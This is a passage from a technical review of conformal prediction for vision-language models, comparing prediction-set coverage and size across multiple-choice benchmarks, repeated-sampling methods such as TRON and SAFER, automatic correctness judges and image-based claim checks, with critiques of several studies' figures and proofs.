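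The theorem also tells us little about errors in describing what a photograph shows, such as a bowl of apples. Kalai and Vempala distinguish invented facts from statements that contradict a document the model has been given, as in translation or summarising. They see no clear statistical argument that such contradictions must occur, because a system that can check its output against the document can discard statements that contradict it. The same reasoning applies to a photograph if the system can check its answer against the image. The theorem applies better to errors about facts the photograph doesn't show, such as the name of a stranger in it, when the right name appeared in the training data once or not at all.

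## Tests on multiple-choice visual questions

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case for prediction sets because the right answer is always among the listed options. Several groups have tested prediction sets on vision-language models in this format. Coverage is usually near or above the target, as expected from the theorem, so it is more useful to examine how large the sets are and which questions the reported figures include.

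### Accuracy and set size in 2024

Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on five benchmarks: MMBench (general perception and reasoning), OODCV-VQA (counting objects in unusual images), ScienceQA (school science), SEED-Bench (scenes and objects) and AI2D (science diagrams). They gave every question four options, adding random wrong ones where needed, then added "I don't know" and "None of the above" for a total of six. They read each model's probabilities for the letters A to F and calibrated on half of each benchmark at a risk level of 0.1. They then averaged the set sizes from two scores, $1-p$ and the adaptive score.

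They also computed each model's expected calibration error (ECE) to check whether it was correlated with accuracy and set size. The three measures ranked the models differently. These are five of the ten models in their main comparison, whose language models have 2.7 to 13 billion parameters:

| Model | Accuracy (rank) | Options per set (rank) | ECE (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 72.9% (1) | 2.36 (1) | 0.065 (5) |
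| Monkey-Chat | 71.3% (2) | 2.93 (9) | 0.051 (3) |
| CogAgent-VQA | 67.3% (6) | 2.52 (3) | 0.049 (2) |
| MoE-LLaVA-Phi2 | 67.0% (8) | 2.55 (4) | 0.073 (7) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 62.7% (10) | 3.07 (10) | 0.035 (1) |

On AI2D, Monkey-Chat was 12 percentage points more accurate than MoE-LLaVA but had larger prediction sets, averaging 3.19 options against 2.92. Kostumov and colleagues conclude that accuracy and uncertainty are not aligned. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten models, because the rank correlation between high accuracy and small sets is 0.43, and 0.68 without Monkey-Chat.

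### Why a more accurate model can need longer lists

Accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest probability. When prediction sets are built with the score $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives an option, their size depends heavily on how much probability the right answer gets when the model is wrong.

Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, assigning a probability of 0.94 to the right answer and 0.02 to each wrong one. On the other 20, it assigns 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the others, including the right answer. Covering 90 of the 100 questions requires a threshold of 0.01 or lower, so every set contains all four options. Model B answers only 70 correctly, but its top option always gets 0.60, and when that option is wrong, the right answer comes second with 0.30. A threshold of 0.30 therefore covers all 100 questions, with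 at most two options in each set. Model A is more accurate, but its confident errors make the set larger for every question.

This may not be what happened to Monkey-Chat, whose ECE was the third lowest. Kostumov and colleagues found no correlation between ECE and set size, and they therefore argue against using ECE to measure uncertainty. But ECE and set size measure different things. A model that is right 63% of the time and gives its answers probabilities of about 63% is well calibrated, and it still has to list several options to reach 90%.

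Set size should also be compared with a baseline such as random selection, which has to keep 90% of the options to reach 90% coverage. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a text-only test, reports sets containing between 63% and 89% of the options, depending on the model and language. With the six options used by Kostumov and colleagues, random selection would keep an average of 5.4. However, two of the six are never right, and choosing at random among the other four would keep an average of 3.6. The measured averages of 2.4 to 3.1 are smaller than that, but not by much.

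### A larger test with newer models

In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on six benchmarks, again at a risk level of 0.1. They could read token probabilities for 16 of them. More accurate models tended to have smaller prediction sets, with a correlation of about −0.75 between accuracy and set size. Their published averages for the 16 models give a stronger correlation of −0.94, compared with −0.54 for the ten models from 2024.

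Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of models. Their average accuracy ranged from 32% to 57% in the newer test but only from 63% to 73% in the older one. When models are nearly equal in accuracy, their individual peculiarities affect the ranking more. Both results are compatible with the idea that much better models have smaller sets and that small differences in accuracy are a poor guide to set size.

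The table shows the range across the 16 models, using the score $1-p$.

| Benchmark | Options, up to | Accuracy | Options per set | Random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceQA | 5 | 53% to 90% | 1.0 to 2.5 | 4.5 |
| AI2D | 6 | 49% to 82% | 1.3 to 3.0 | 5.4 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 5 | 32% to 58% | 2.5 to 4.1 | 4.5 |
| WorldMedQA-V (medical exams) | 6 | 28% to 64% | 2.8 to 4.8 | 5.4 |
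| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 6 | 17% to 38% | 3.8 to 5.1 | 5.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 11% to 34% | 6.8 to 9.2 | 9.0 |

On MMMU-Pro, the prediction sets met the guarantee but gave almost no information. Those of the worst model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged 9.2 of the ten options, slightly more than a random selection would need to meet the guarantee. The models tested were small or older, and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered 76% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly, so its sets could be far smaller.

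Strong models create the opposite problem, because their sets can be too small to show which answers are doubtful. InternVL3-8B answered 90.4% of ScienceQA questions correctly, and its sets averaged 1.0 options with 92.2% coverage. For most of the questions it missed, the set therefore probably held a single wrong answer, which a user can't tell from a single right one. If a model is right 97% of the time, its top answer alone meets a 90% target, and set size becomes informative only at risk levels below 0.03. Calibrating at such levels takes many more labelled questions.

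Even at a well-chosen risk level, set size is a coarse measure of uncertainty, because with four options it can take only a few values. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes this weakness for any task with few classes. At a risk level of 0.1, a set with one option looks the same whether the runner-up had a conformal p-value of 0.09 or 0.01. Chau and Zargarbashi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, compute summaries from all the p-values instead, and find that these often recover information about which cases are more uncertain. The coverage theorem also gives no guarantee about set size. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2023), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, derived estimates and bounds for the average size, which a developer could report next to coverage.

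Set sizes are only comparable at equal coverage, and the adaptive score often gave coverage well above the target. For InternVL3-2B on ScienceQA, the score $1-p$ gave 90.9% coverage with 1.1 options per set, while the adaptive score gave 99.9% with 3.0. Without ties, the theorem limits the average excess over the target to about 0.1 percentage points for a calibration set of this size. Ties are a plausible cause, because when the top option's probability rounds to 1, every running total is 1 and all the options tie. Software that also keeps the option that takes the total past the threshold would have a similar effect. Kostumov and colleagues probably had the same problem, since their coverage averaged 92% to 94% and they mixed the two scores.

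Other results fell short of the target. On MathVision, Molmo-7B's coverage was 85.5% with the score $1-p$ and 83.7% with the adaptive score. With 765 questions in each half of the benchmark, measured coverage would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points under random splitting, so 83.7% is four standard deviations below the target. Perhaps the split was not random and the second half was harder.

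Azad and colleagues also used a third score, defined as the gap between the two highest probabilities. As printed, the score is the same for every option in a question, so each prediction set would have to contain either all the options or none. The reported set sizes don't fit this, so the software computed something else, and it's unclear what these results measure.

The evidence on commercial models is weaker still. Google and Anthropic did not provide token probabilities, so Azad and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write down a likelihood for each option. They checked this substitute by comparing stated likelihoods with token probabilities on GPT-4o-mini, where the rank correlation averaged 0.41 across benchmarks and was 0.06 on MMMU-Pro. They also report the same accuracy, coverage and set sizes for Claude Haiku 4.5 on all six benchmarks, and GPT-4o-mini's own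 results are likewise identical across all six. Six separate measurements would not agree to the last digit, so these results cannot show how either model's performance differs between benchmarks.

### Counting 36 sampled answers

Repeated sampling avoids the need for token probabilities. Ye and Wei tested this approach on ScienceQA and MMMU with eight open models, two each from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 families. Their procedure has five steps:

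1. Ask each question 36 times at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them.
2. Have a small text model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, judge which answers imply each other, and use this to group the answers and match them to the options.
3. Discard the question if none of the 36 answers is right.
4. Take each option's share of the answers as its probability $f$, and $1-f$ as its nonconformity score.
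5. Split the questions at random into a calibration set and a test set, compute the threshold and measure the miss rate, and average this over 100 splits.

The share is a noisy estimate of the model's true probability for an option. If that probability is 0.5, the share from 36 draws has a standard deviation of 0.08. This noise can make the sets larger, but the guarantee still holds because the noise affects calibration and test questions alike.

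At a risk level of 0.2, the miss rate averaged about 0.19 on ScienceQA and 0.16 to 0.18 on MMMU, depending on how much of the data was used for calibration. Ye and Wei present these low rates as a success of the method, but the MMMU rates show that the prediction sets there are larger than the target requires. Without tied scores, the average miss rate would be at least 0.19 even with only 100 calibration questions. Ties probably explain the difference, because many right answers have exactly the same share of the 36 draws.

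Ties also explain a plateau that Ye and Wei observed. On ScienceQA, the miss rate of Qwen2-VL-7B stopped rising once the risk level passed 0.6, which they attribute to nearly perfect answers. If all 36 answers to a question are right, the score is 0, and no threshold can exclude the right answer. A model that does this on 40% of questions therefore can't have a miss rate above 60%, even if the user allows 80%.

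The smallest model, InternVL2-1B, produced very large sets on MMMU at a risk level of 0.1. A right answer that appears once in 36 draws has a score of 35/36, or 0.97. If this is true of more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the threshold is 35/36, and each set contains every option that appears even once in the model's answers. An option with a probability of 0.10 appears at least once in 98% of samples of 36 draws, so nearly all the options will appear if the model's answers are spread out. With a model this weak, only a high threshold can keep the guarantee, although Ye and Wei say that scores near 1 inflate the threshold "artificially".

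Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* and found that methods without access to token probabilities had, on average, smaller prediction sets and coverage closer to the target than methods that used them. They had expected the opposite. Methods for vision-language models also tended to exceed the target coverage, which fits the results above. However, the averages compare studies with different models and tasks, and a sampling method can look better than it is if a study leaves out the questions on which sampling fails.

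### The discarded questions

Step 3 of Ye and Wei's procedure does exactly that, and they do not report how many questions it removed. Suppose it was 15%. Coverage of 90% on the remaining 85% then means

$$0.90 \times 0.85 = 76.5\%$$

of all questions, because a set cannot contain an answer that the model never produced.

The filter mostly removes questions on which the model almost never gives the right answer, including those where it repeats one wrong answer with high confidence. Those confident errors are the most important cases for a method meant to deal with confident hallucinations. A right answer with a probability of 0.10 is missing from all 36 draws only 2% of the time, but this rises to 16% at a probability of 0.05 and 48% at 0.02. If a model answers "peaches" 97% of the time and the correct "apples" 2% of the time, the question has about an even chance of being discarded.

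Users of the system cannot apply the same filter, because it requires the right answer. The coverage Ye and Wei measured is therefore for a selection of questions that users could not reproduce.

There was no need to discard multiple-choice questions whose right answer was never sampled. The options are known, so an option that is never sampled can have a share of 0 and a score of 1, and its question can stay in the calibration set. With 15% of right answers missing from the samples and a risk level of 0.2, the threshold can still be below 1, and the guarantee then applies to all questions. At a risk level of 0.1, the threshold would be 1 and every set would include all the options. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which samples answers from text models, describes the same complication for calibration. Free-text questions have no list of options, so the miss rate can't fall below the share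 of questions whose right answer is never sampled.

### Coverage on new data and without the image

Ye and Wei split their data at random, which guarantees exchangeability, so a miss rate below 0.2 only shows that their software does what the theorem describes. They suggest the method for healthcare and autonomous systems but tested it only on school and university questions. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) raises a related objection to the tests by Kostumov and colleagues, that the inputs in standard benchmarks contain little inherent uncertainty.

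Azad and colleagues tried a harder test, setting the threshold on one benchmark and measuring coverage on another. With the adaptive score, coverage averaged 92.8%, compared with 93.5% when the calibration and test questions came from the same benchmark. The 92.8% average combines large errors in both directions, although they describe it as strong generalisation. With a threshold from MMMU-Pro, coverage was only 83% on MMMU and on the medical benchmark. Coverage on MMMU-Pro was 100% with a threshold from AI2D. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro was low, so the sets probably included almost every option.

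The hardest benchmark, MMMU-Pro, gave the least protective threshold. One possible reason is that models spread their probabilities over its ten options, so the running total up to the right answer often stays well below 1. On a benchmark where the same model is more confident, a right answer ranked second or third can have a running total very close to 1, and the threshold borrowed from MMMU-Pro excludes it.

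In their abstract, Ye and Wei list "cross-modal consistency verification" as a component of the 2025 procedure, but the only verification they describe is a comparison of answers by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which receives only the text. A misreading of the image that is repeated 36 times therefore still gets the best possible score. Other researchers have built scores that compare an answer with the image.

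The benchmarks can hide this gap because models can answer many of the questions without the image. If a model can rule out two of four options from the wording of a question, it can reach 90% coverage with sets of about two options without using the image. Azad and colleagues found the smallest sets on ScienceQA and suggest that models handle uncertainty better when images support the text instead of carrying the main information. But the sets would also be small if many ScienceQA questions did not need the image.

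Comparing set sizes with and without the images would help separate these explanations. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, Zhang and Bates (2026) prove that, in standard classification settings, the reduction in set size from extra information lies between two generalised measures of information, up to error terms for the model and the finite sample. They also show that set size and Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure, can rank the same inputs differently. A small reduction from adding the images would not prove that a model ignores them, since it may get the same information from the text.

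### Smaller sets from varied wording

Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) try to shrink the prediction sets with a better score in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*. A single run can give a weak candidate answer a high probability by chance, so they score each candidate under many paraphrases and check whether it still ranks near the top.

Suppose ten wordings of the fruit question put "peaches" first six times and last four times, and "apples" first four times and second six times. Peaches win more often, but apples are always in the top two. The method computes how often each candidate is among the top $k$ of $K$:

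$$V_{k/K} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\text{candidate is among the top } k \text{ in wording } m\}.$$

The candidate's r-value is the smallest fraction $k/K$ at which this share reaches a required level. If that level were 80% for every fraction, apples would have an r-value of 2/4 and peaches 4/4, so apples would rank higher. The r-value serves as the nonconformity score, and calibration proceeds as usual.

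The main tests use CLIP and similar models to classify images by comparing each photograph with a text description of each class. GPT-4.1 paraphrased these descriptions. On ImageNet, with a target of 95%, the average set shrank from 10.1 classes to 5.7. Most of this reduction came from using several paraphrases, since simply averaging their scores before calibration reduced the average set to 6.9 classes.

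The benefit also declines as models improve. Across eight newer models, the reduction in set size relative to a single run ranged from 33.5% for the least accurate model to 4.0% for the most accurate. On MMLU, a text-only test with four options per question, a small Llama model's sets shrank from 2.87 options with averaging to 2.75 in marketing, and from 3.42 to 3.31 in clinical knowledge. Zeng and colleagues did not test visual question answering, where short lists of options would probably limit the gain in the same way.

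The method's guarantee could be weakened because the printed rule keeps only candidates whose r-value is strictly below the threshold, while the proof requires keeping those at the threshold too. With four options, r-values based on counting ranks can take only four values, so ties are common and leaving them out could greatly reduce coverage. In the ImageNet tests, however, measured coverage stayed close to 95%.

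Another way to improve the sets is to give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new one. In *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) found that weighting images by the cosine similarity between their features and those of the new image did not improve on ordinary calibration, but applying a nonlinear transformation to the similarities produced smaller sets on average, with the same marginal guarantee.

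Neither approach detects a wrong answer that the model gives every time. If the wrong answer "peaches" comes first in all ten wordings, its r-value is 1/4, the best possible.

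## Tests on open-ended answers drawn by repeated sampling

If the question "Which fruit is in the bowl?" comes without options, there is no list of answers to score, so the candidates have to come from the model, usually through repeated sampling. Software then has to decide which answers mean the same thing and, for the calibration questions, which are correct. It can make mistakes in either step, and the model may never produce the right answer.

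How answers are grouped affects the usual confidence score, which is an answer's share of the draws. Suppose ten draws give "peaches" four times, "apples" three times and "red apples" three times. "Peaches" has the highest score, 0.4, if the software counts exact wordings, but merging the two apple answers gives them a combined score of 0.6.

A common test for whether to merge two answers is bidirectional entailment. A small language model, trained to decide whether one text implies another, compares the two answers, each attached to the question. The software merges them only if each implies the other. A strict version might keep the apple answers apart, because "red apples" implies "apples" but not the reverse, and peaches would still have the largest share. The test can also match A with B and B with C but not A with C, so the shares may need rescaling to add up to one.

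### A calibrated rule for when to stop

The approach goes back to Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their algorithm repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if the model gave it too low a probability (adjusted for length), or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws.

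If every draw had an independent 30% chance of being right, seven draws would be enough for a 90% chance of at least one right answer, because $1 - 0.7^7 \approx 0.92$. In practice, the chance is unknown and varies between prompts, so the stopping rule needs calibration. Quach and colleagues choose the thresholds for probability, similarity and set confidence together, using the hypothesis tests from *Learn then Test*. With 95% probability over the calibration sample, the sets contain an acceptable answer at the chosen rate.

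One of their three tasks was writing reports on chest X-rays, using a small model trained for the purpose. The other two, summarizing news and answering trivia questions, used only text. Average miss rates over 100 trials never exceeded the target. For trivia, stopping rules based on the answers' probabilities gave sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted draws, averaged over risk levels. For the longer reports and summaries, counting draws gave sets of comparable size. The likely reason is that the probability of a long text depends heavily on its wording, which has little to do with whether its content is acceptable.

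### TRON: how many answers to draw and which to keep

*Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRON, which works with vision-language models and needs only the text of their answers. Unlike the stopping rule, it draws the same number of answers for every new question. Its first calibration sets that number, and its second determines which answers to keep.

For each of $N$ calibration questions, let $r_i$ be the number of draws up to and including the first correct one. The number of draws for each new question is the $k$-th smallest of these values, with $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Suppose nine calibration questions got their first correct answers on draws 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 15. At a risk level of $\alpha = 0.2$, $k$ is 8, so the method draws six answers for each new question. By the usual ranking argument,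 the probability that at least one of the six is correct is at least 80%.

The second calibration has its own risk level, $\beta$. The software groups the sampled answers by meaning and gives each answer a nonconformity score of one minus its group's share of the samples. The threshold is a quantile of the correct answers' scores on the calibration questions, and the prediction set keeps every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

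A prediction set can miss in two ways: no draw was correct, or the filter removed the correct ones. Let $a$ be the probability that no draw is correct, and $b$ the probability that the filter removes all the correct answers when there are some. If $a \leq \alpha$ and $b \leq \beta$, then

$$P(\text{miss}) = a + (1-a)\,b = 1 - (1-a)(1-b) \leq 1 - (1-\alpha)(1-\beta) = \alpha + \beta - \alpha\beta.$$

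With both risk levels at 0.1, the bound is 0.19, so the sets should contain a correct answer at least 81% of the time. The paper's main text omits the factor $(1-a)$ from the sum, which would give a bound of 0.20. The proof in the appendix includes the factor, as do the slides by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) for the machine-learning conference ICLR.

The proof of $b \leq \beta$ has a gap. It covers only new questions with a correct answer among the draws, but the second threshold is set using all $N$ calibration questions, including those that needed more draws, like the one that needed 15. Correct answers to such questions tend to be rare, so including them probably makes the filter more lenient and the sets larger. The score also depends on the number of draws, which is chosen from the same calibration data, so the second step strictly needs a separate batch of questions.

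Wang and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial ones on four datasets of questions about videos. Video-MME and NExT-QA are multiple-choice, while MSVD and MUSIC-AVQA, which asks about musical performances, are open-ended. The table shows results for four of the eight models, with both risk levels set to 0.1. Accuracy is how often the most frequent answer is correct, and set size is the number of answers left after the software removes duplicates.

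| Model | Video-MME: accuracy, answers per set | NExT-QA | MUSIC-AVQA | MSVD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoLLaMA-7B | 38.1%, 2.81 | 46.1%, 2.68 | 78.7%, 1.97 | 78.3%, 1.63 |
| PandaGPT-13B | 48.8%, 2.24 | 58.9%, 2.20 | 82.7%, 2.03 | 86.0%, 2.21 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 73.1%, 1.15 | 76.3%, 1.15 | 85.2%, 1.59 | 86.7%, 1.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.3%, 1.14 | 82.5%, 1.08 | 86.3%, 1.43 | 85.7%, 1.21 |

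On the open-ended datasets, many of these sets are larger than necessary. In ten of the 16 combinations of model and open-ended dataset, the most frequent answer alone was right more than 81% of the time, so one answer per question would have met the target. PandaGPT-13B's top answer was right 86% of the time on MSVD, yet its sets averaged 2.21 answers. An answer's share of a few draws is a coarse score, and it is less reliable when the grouping fails to merge paraphrases.

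Wang and colleagues report that miss rates stayed within the bound on all four datasets. On Video-MME, they were between 0.177 and 0.181 for four open models. Rates somewhat below the bound are expected because the number of draws must be a whole number and many questions tie. Replacing the share with a score that also gives partial credit for similar answers cut PandaGPT-7B's sets from 2.70 to 2.42 answers, with a miss rate of 0.168. For Gemini-1.5-Pro on the same dataset, it lowered the highest miss rate across set sizes from 0.207 to 0.167. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, where judging an answer is easy.

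The test on still images was small, using PandaGPT-13B and GPT-4o on 1,200 questions from the VQA dataset, 200 of them for calibration. Wang and colleagues note that miss rates can slightly exceed the target in practice. With 200 calibration questions and a risk level of 0.1, the true coverage of a single threshold has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a miss rate slightly above the target does not indicate a fault.

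They also muted parts of the videos' soundtracks and found that set sizes changed, which they took as evidence that sound makes the models more certain.

### When none of the draws is correct

For TRON to work, the model must eventually answer every calibration question correctly. If it never does for some question, $r_i$ is undefined. Leaving such questions out limits the guarantee to questions that the model can answer, which is the same problem that discarded questions create in the 2025 study by Ye and Wei.

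*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025), which has the same first author as the TRON paper, measured the effect on text questions. When the test set included questions that never got a correct answer, TRON sometimes missed its target. With OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA and a first-step risk level of 3%, more than 6% of questions had no correct answer among the draws. We would expect about that rate if the model could not answer 3% of questions and TRON missed 3% of the rest, since $1 - 0.97 \times 0.97 \approx 5.9\%$.

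SAFER counts these questions as misses and sets a maximum number of draws. For each number of draws up to that maximum, it computes an upper limit on the true miss rate that holds with 95% confidence, then picks the smallest number whose limit is below $\alpha$. If no number qualifies, SAFER produces no sets at that risk level. Otherwise, it calibrates the filter only on questions that got a correct answer within the chosen number of draws, which fixes the mismatch in TRON's second step.

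On TriviaQA with $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the combined bound is 9.75%, and five models had miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9%. In another TriviaQA test, with $\beta = 0.1$, the filter reduced Llama-3.1-8B's sets from 7.9 answers to 5.5. The paper states the combined bound with 95% confidence, but that confidence does not apply to the combined bound because the second step uses conformal risk control, which limits only the average over calibration samples.

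SAFER uses no images in its main tests, but it also includes a test on MM-Vet, which has only 217 image questions. If half of them are used for calibration, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 2.7% even when every calibration question gets a correct answer, so a developer could not certify a 1% risk level.

Li and colleagues, in their 2026 work on coverage for sampled answers, turn the same limit into a number that a developer can compute in advance. Yuanchang Ye, the first author of the 2025 multiple-choice study, is a co-author. Instead of discarding questions without a correct draw, the new method counts them. For each calibration question, let $l_i$ be 1 if none of the $K$ draws is correct and 0 otherwise. The minimum achievable risk is

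$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i.$$

With 150 such failures among 999 calibration questions, the lowest risk level the method can offer is 150/1000, or 15%. A better way of scoring the answers would not lower it.

The threshold rule comes from conformal risk control. Each answer has a reliability score $F$ between 0 and 1, the set keeps answers with $F \geq 1-\lambda$, and the loss is 1 when it keeps no correct answer. The developer picks the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the risk level. Because the rule counts the new question as a miss, the example gives 151/1000 even when the set keeps every draw, so the risk level must be at least 15.1%, slightly above the stated minimum. SAFER's stricter first step would need about 17%. The 15% is also an estimate, and the true share of questions without a correct draw could easily be 13% or 17%.

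Li and colleagues tested five text-only models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on six datasets that included medical and financial questions. They used 4,000 questions from each dataset, drew 20 answers per question and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Coverage typically fell short of the target when the risk level was set below the minimum achievable risk, but stayed close to or above the target at risk levels above that minimum. Changing the reliability score had little effect on coverage but changed the size of the prediction sets, as the theory predicts.

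More draws lowered the minimum risk, but by less and less. If a model has a 10% chance of giving the right answer on each draw, the chance that every draw is wrong is 12% with 20 draws and 1.5% with 40. If the chance of a right answer is 0.1%, those figures are 98% and 96%. The failures that remain after many draws are therefore mostly on questions like those Ye and Wei discarded, including ones where the model hallucinates confidently.

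Li and colleagues also found that the 20 sampled answers included a correct one more often than the model's single most likely answer was correct. They argue that sets make better use of what a model can do. But this comparison counts the model as right if any of the 20 answers is correct, and a user would still have to work out which one that is.

Li and colleagues used no images, but the same limit applies to any model whose answers are sampled, including vision-language models. Varying the number of draws per input can make better use of a fixed total. Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*, give more draws to inputs where extra draws are likely to find something the earlier ones missed. Their method is for continuous outputs, not text. On taxi routes, with an average of five draws per input, it made the prediction sets about 37% smaller in area. The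 stopping rule of Quach and colleagues already varies the number of draws for text. Neither method can help when the model has almost no chance of producing the answer.

### How the judge of correctness affects the guarantee

A multiple-choice answer is correct if its letter matches the key. *Conformal Language Modeling* and the later studies instead use an automatic judge, a program that compares each free-text answer with a reference answer. The guarantee is then that the set contains an answer the judge would accept.

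TRON uses the same entailment model to group the answers and judge them. If the model treats "apples" and "red apples" as different, it can split the right answer's share of the draws and mark some correct answers wrong. For the X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues used CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels from a report. They accepted a generated report if all 14 labels matched those from the radiologist's report. Two reports could agree on every label and still place a finding in different lungs.

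Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the judge rejects some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, because any set with an accepted answer then contains a correct one. A stricter judge does lead to larger sets and a higher minimum risk, as Li and colleagues found when they required closer similarity between an answer and the reference.

Wrong acceptances weaken the guarantee. Let $\eta$ be the share of questions for which the judge accepts something in the set although every answer in it is wrong. Then

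$$P(\text{the set contains a truly correct answer}) \geq 1 - \alpha - \eta.$$

With a risk level of 0.1 and $\eta = 0.08$, this guarantees only 82%. A judge based on sentence similarity could make such mistakes with "two apples" and "three apples", which differ by one word.

Drawing more answers gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of accepting each distinct wrong answer, independently of the others. If a model gives 20 different wrong answers to a question, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. If the model repeats one wrong answer 20 times, the chance is still 2%. When the minimum achievable risk falls with more draws, part of the fall could therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

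*SAFER* includes tests with four judges: sentence similarity, word overlap, two-way entailment and a small language model asked whether the answers match. The miss rates stayed within the bound for each judge, but they varied. For OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the miss rate was 4.8% with the language model, 5.7% with word overlap and 9.4% with entailment. Wang and colleagues recalibrated for each judge, so these rates describe different prediction sets, but a miss rate still means little without knowing which judge produced it. Each test used the same judge for calibration and for measuring misses, so the results cannot reveal the judge's own errors.

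Quach and colleagues consider human judgement the most reliable option, but an expensive one. The system needs the judge only for calibration and testing. Even so, 1,000 calibration questions with 20 draws each produce 20,000 answers to check, though grouping identical ones would reduce the work. The developer could instead estimate $\eta$ by having people check a random sample of the sets that the automatic judge counted as correct. The developer can then lower the risk level to compensate, as long as the new level stays above the minimum achievable risk.

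## Tests of scores that check an answer against the image

An image check measures how well an answer agrees with the image, or how much the answer depends on the image. It can expose an error that the model makes every time, which sampling more answers cannot. Researchers have mainly used such checks to remove wrong claims from image descriptions, but they can also use the scores to build prediction sets.

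### Four image checks

Each check scores a claim $c$ about an image $v$, such as "There are peaches in the bowl."

The simplest uses a separate model to measure how well the image and the claim match. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP, which turns the image into a vector $f(v)$ and the claim into a vector $g(c)$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

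$$r_{\text{CLIP}}(v, c) = \frac{f(v) \cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(v)\rVert \, \lVert g(c)\rVert}.$$

This works with any model that returns text. The other three checks need access to token probabilities.

A claim that comes from the image should become less likely when the image is gone. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, feed the claim to the model and average the log-probabilities of its tokens, first with the real image and then with an all-black one, $\varnothing$:

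$$\ell(v, c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_t \log p(c_t \mid v, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}), \qquad s_{\text{blank}}(v, c) = \ell(v, c) - \ell(\varnothing, c).$$

Suppose the average for "peaches" is −0.9 with the photograph and −1.0 without it, while the average for "apples" is −1.1 with the photograph and −2.0 without it. The model assigns a higher likelihood to the peaches claim, but the photograph raises its average by only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the apples claim. ConfLVLM, the system built by Li and colleagues, includes a similar score that leaves out the image.

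Instead of removing the whole image, one can change only the part or property that the claim is about:

$$s_T(v, c) = \ell(v, c) - \ell(T(v), c).$$

Here $T$ might black out the fruit, or mirror the photograph to test a claim that the bowl is left of a jug. Mirroring makes a true claim about left and right false, and a false one true, so the score should be positive for true claims and negative for false ones. If the model is biased towards the word "left", that bias raises both terms and cancels out. A crop should instead make a supported claim easier to confirm, so Xu and colleagues take the highest likelihood over the full image and several crops, then subtract the likelihood for the black image.

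The last check asks the model for a verdict. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, show the model the image again, ask whether the claim is true, and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$s_{\text{verdict}}(v, c) = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid v, c)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid v, c) + P(\text{No} \mid v, c)}.$$

All four scores are higher for claims that look better supported, so the negative of any of them can serve as a nonconformity score. For a visual question, the developer writes each candidate answer as a claim and picks the threshold as usual. The coverage guarantee holds whichever score is used, but the choice affects which answers stay in the set.

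Checking each answer as a separate claim could matter for confident hallucinations. If the model gives "peaches" a probability of 0.97, at most 0.03 is left for "apples", which drops out of the set. The probabilities of "yes" for separate claims don't have to add up to 1, so the model might give the peaches claim 0.96 and the apples claim 0.93, and a threshold of 0.90 would keep both. However, the experiments below filter claims rather than build such sets, so they only measure how well the checks separate right claims from wrong ones.

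### A different promise

A prediction set is safe if it includes the right answer, even alongside wrong ones, so the safest set lists every option. A claim filter is safe if all the claims it keeps are right, even if it drops other right ones, so the safest filter returns nothing.

ConfLVLM works in four steps:

1. The vision-language model describes the image.
2. A language model splits the description into short claims.
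3. An image check scores each claim, and the filter keeps those above a threshold.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into a new description.

To set the threshold, Li and colleagues give each description an error total. In photographs of everyday scenes, a wrongly named or invented object adds 3 points, and an error about an attribute, position, action or number adds 1. The user chooses a tolerance $\lambda$ and a risk level $\alpha$, and the filter guarantees

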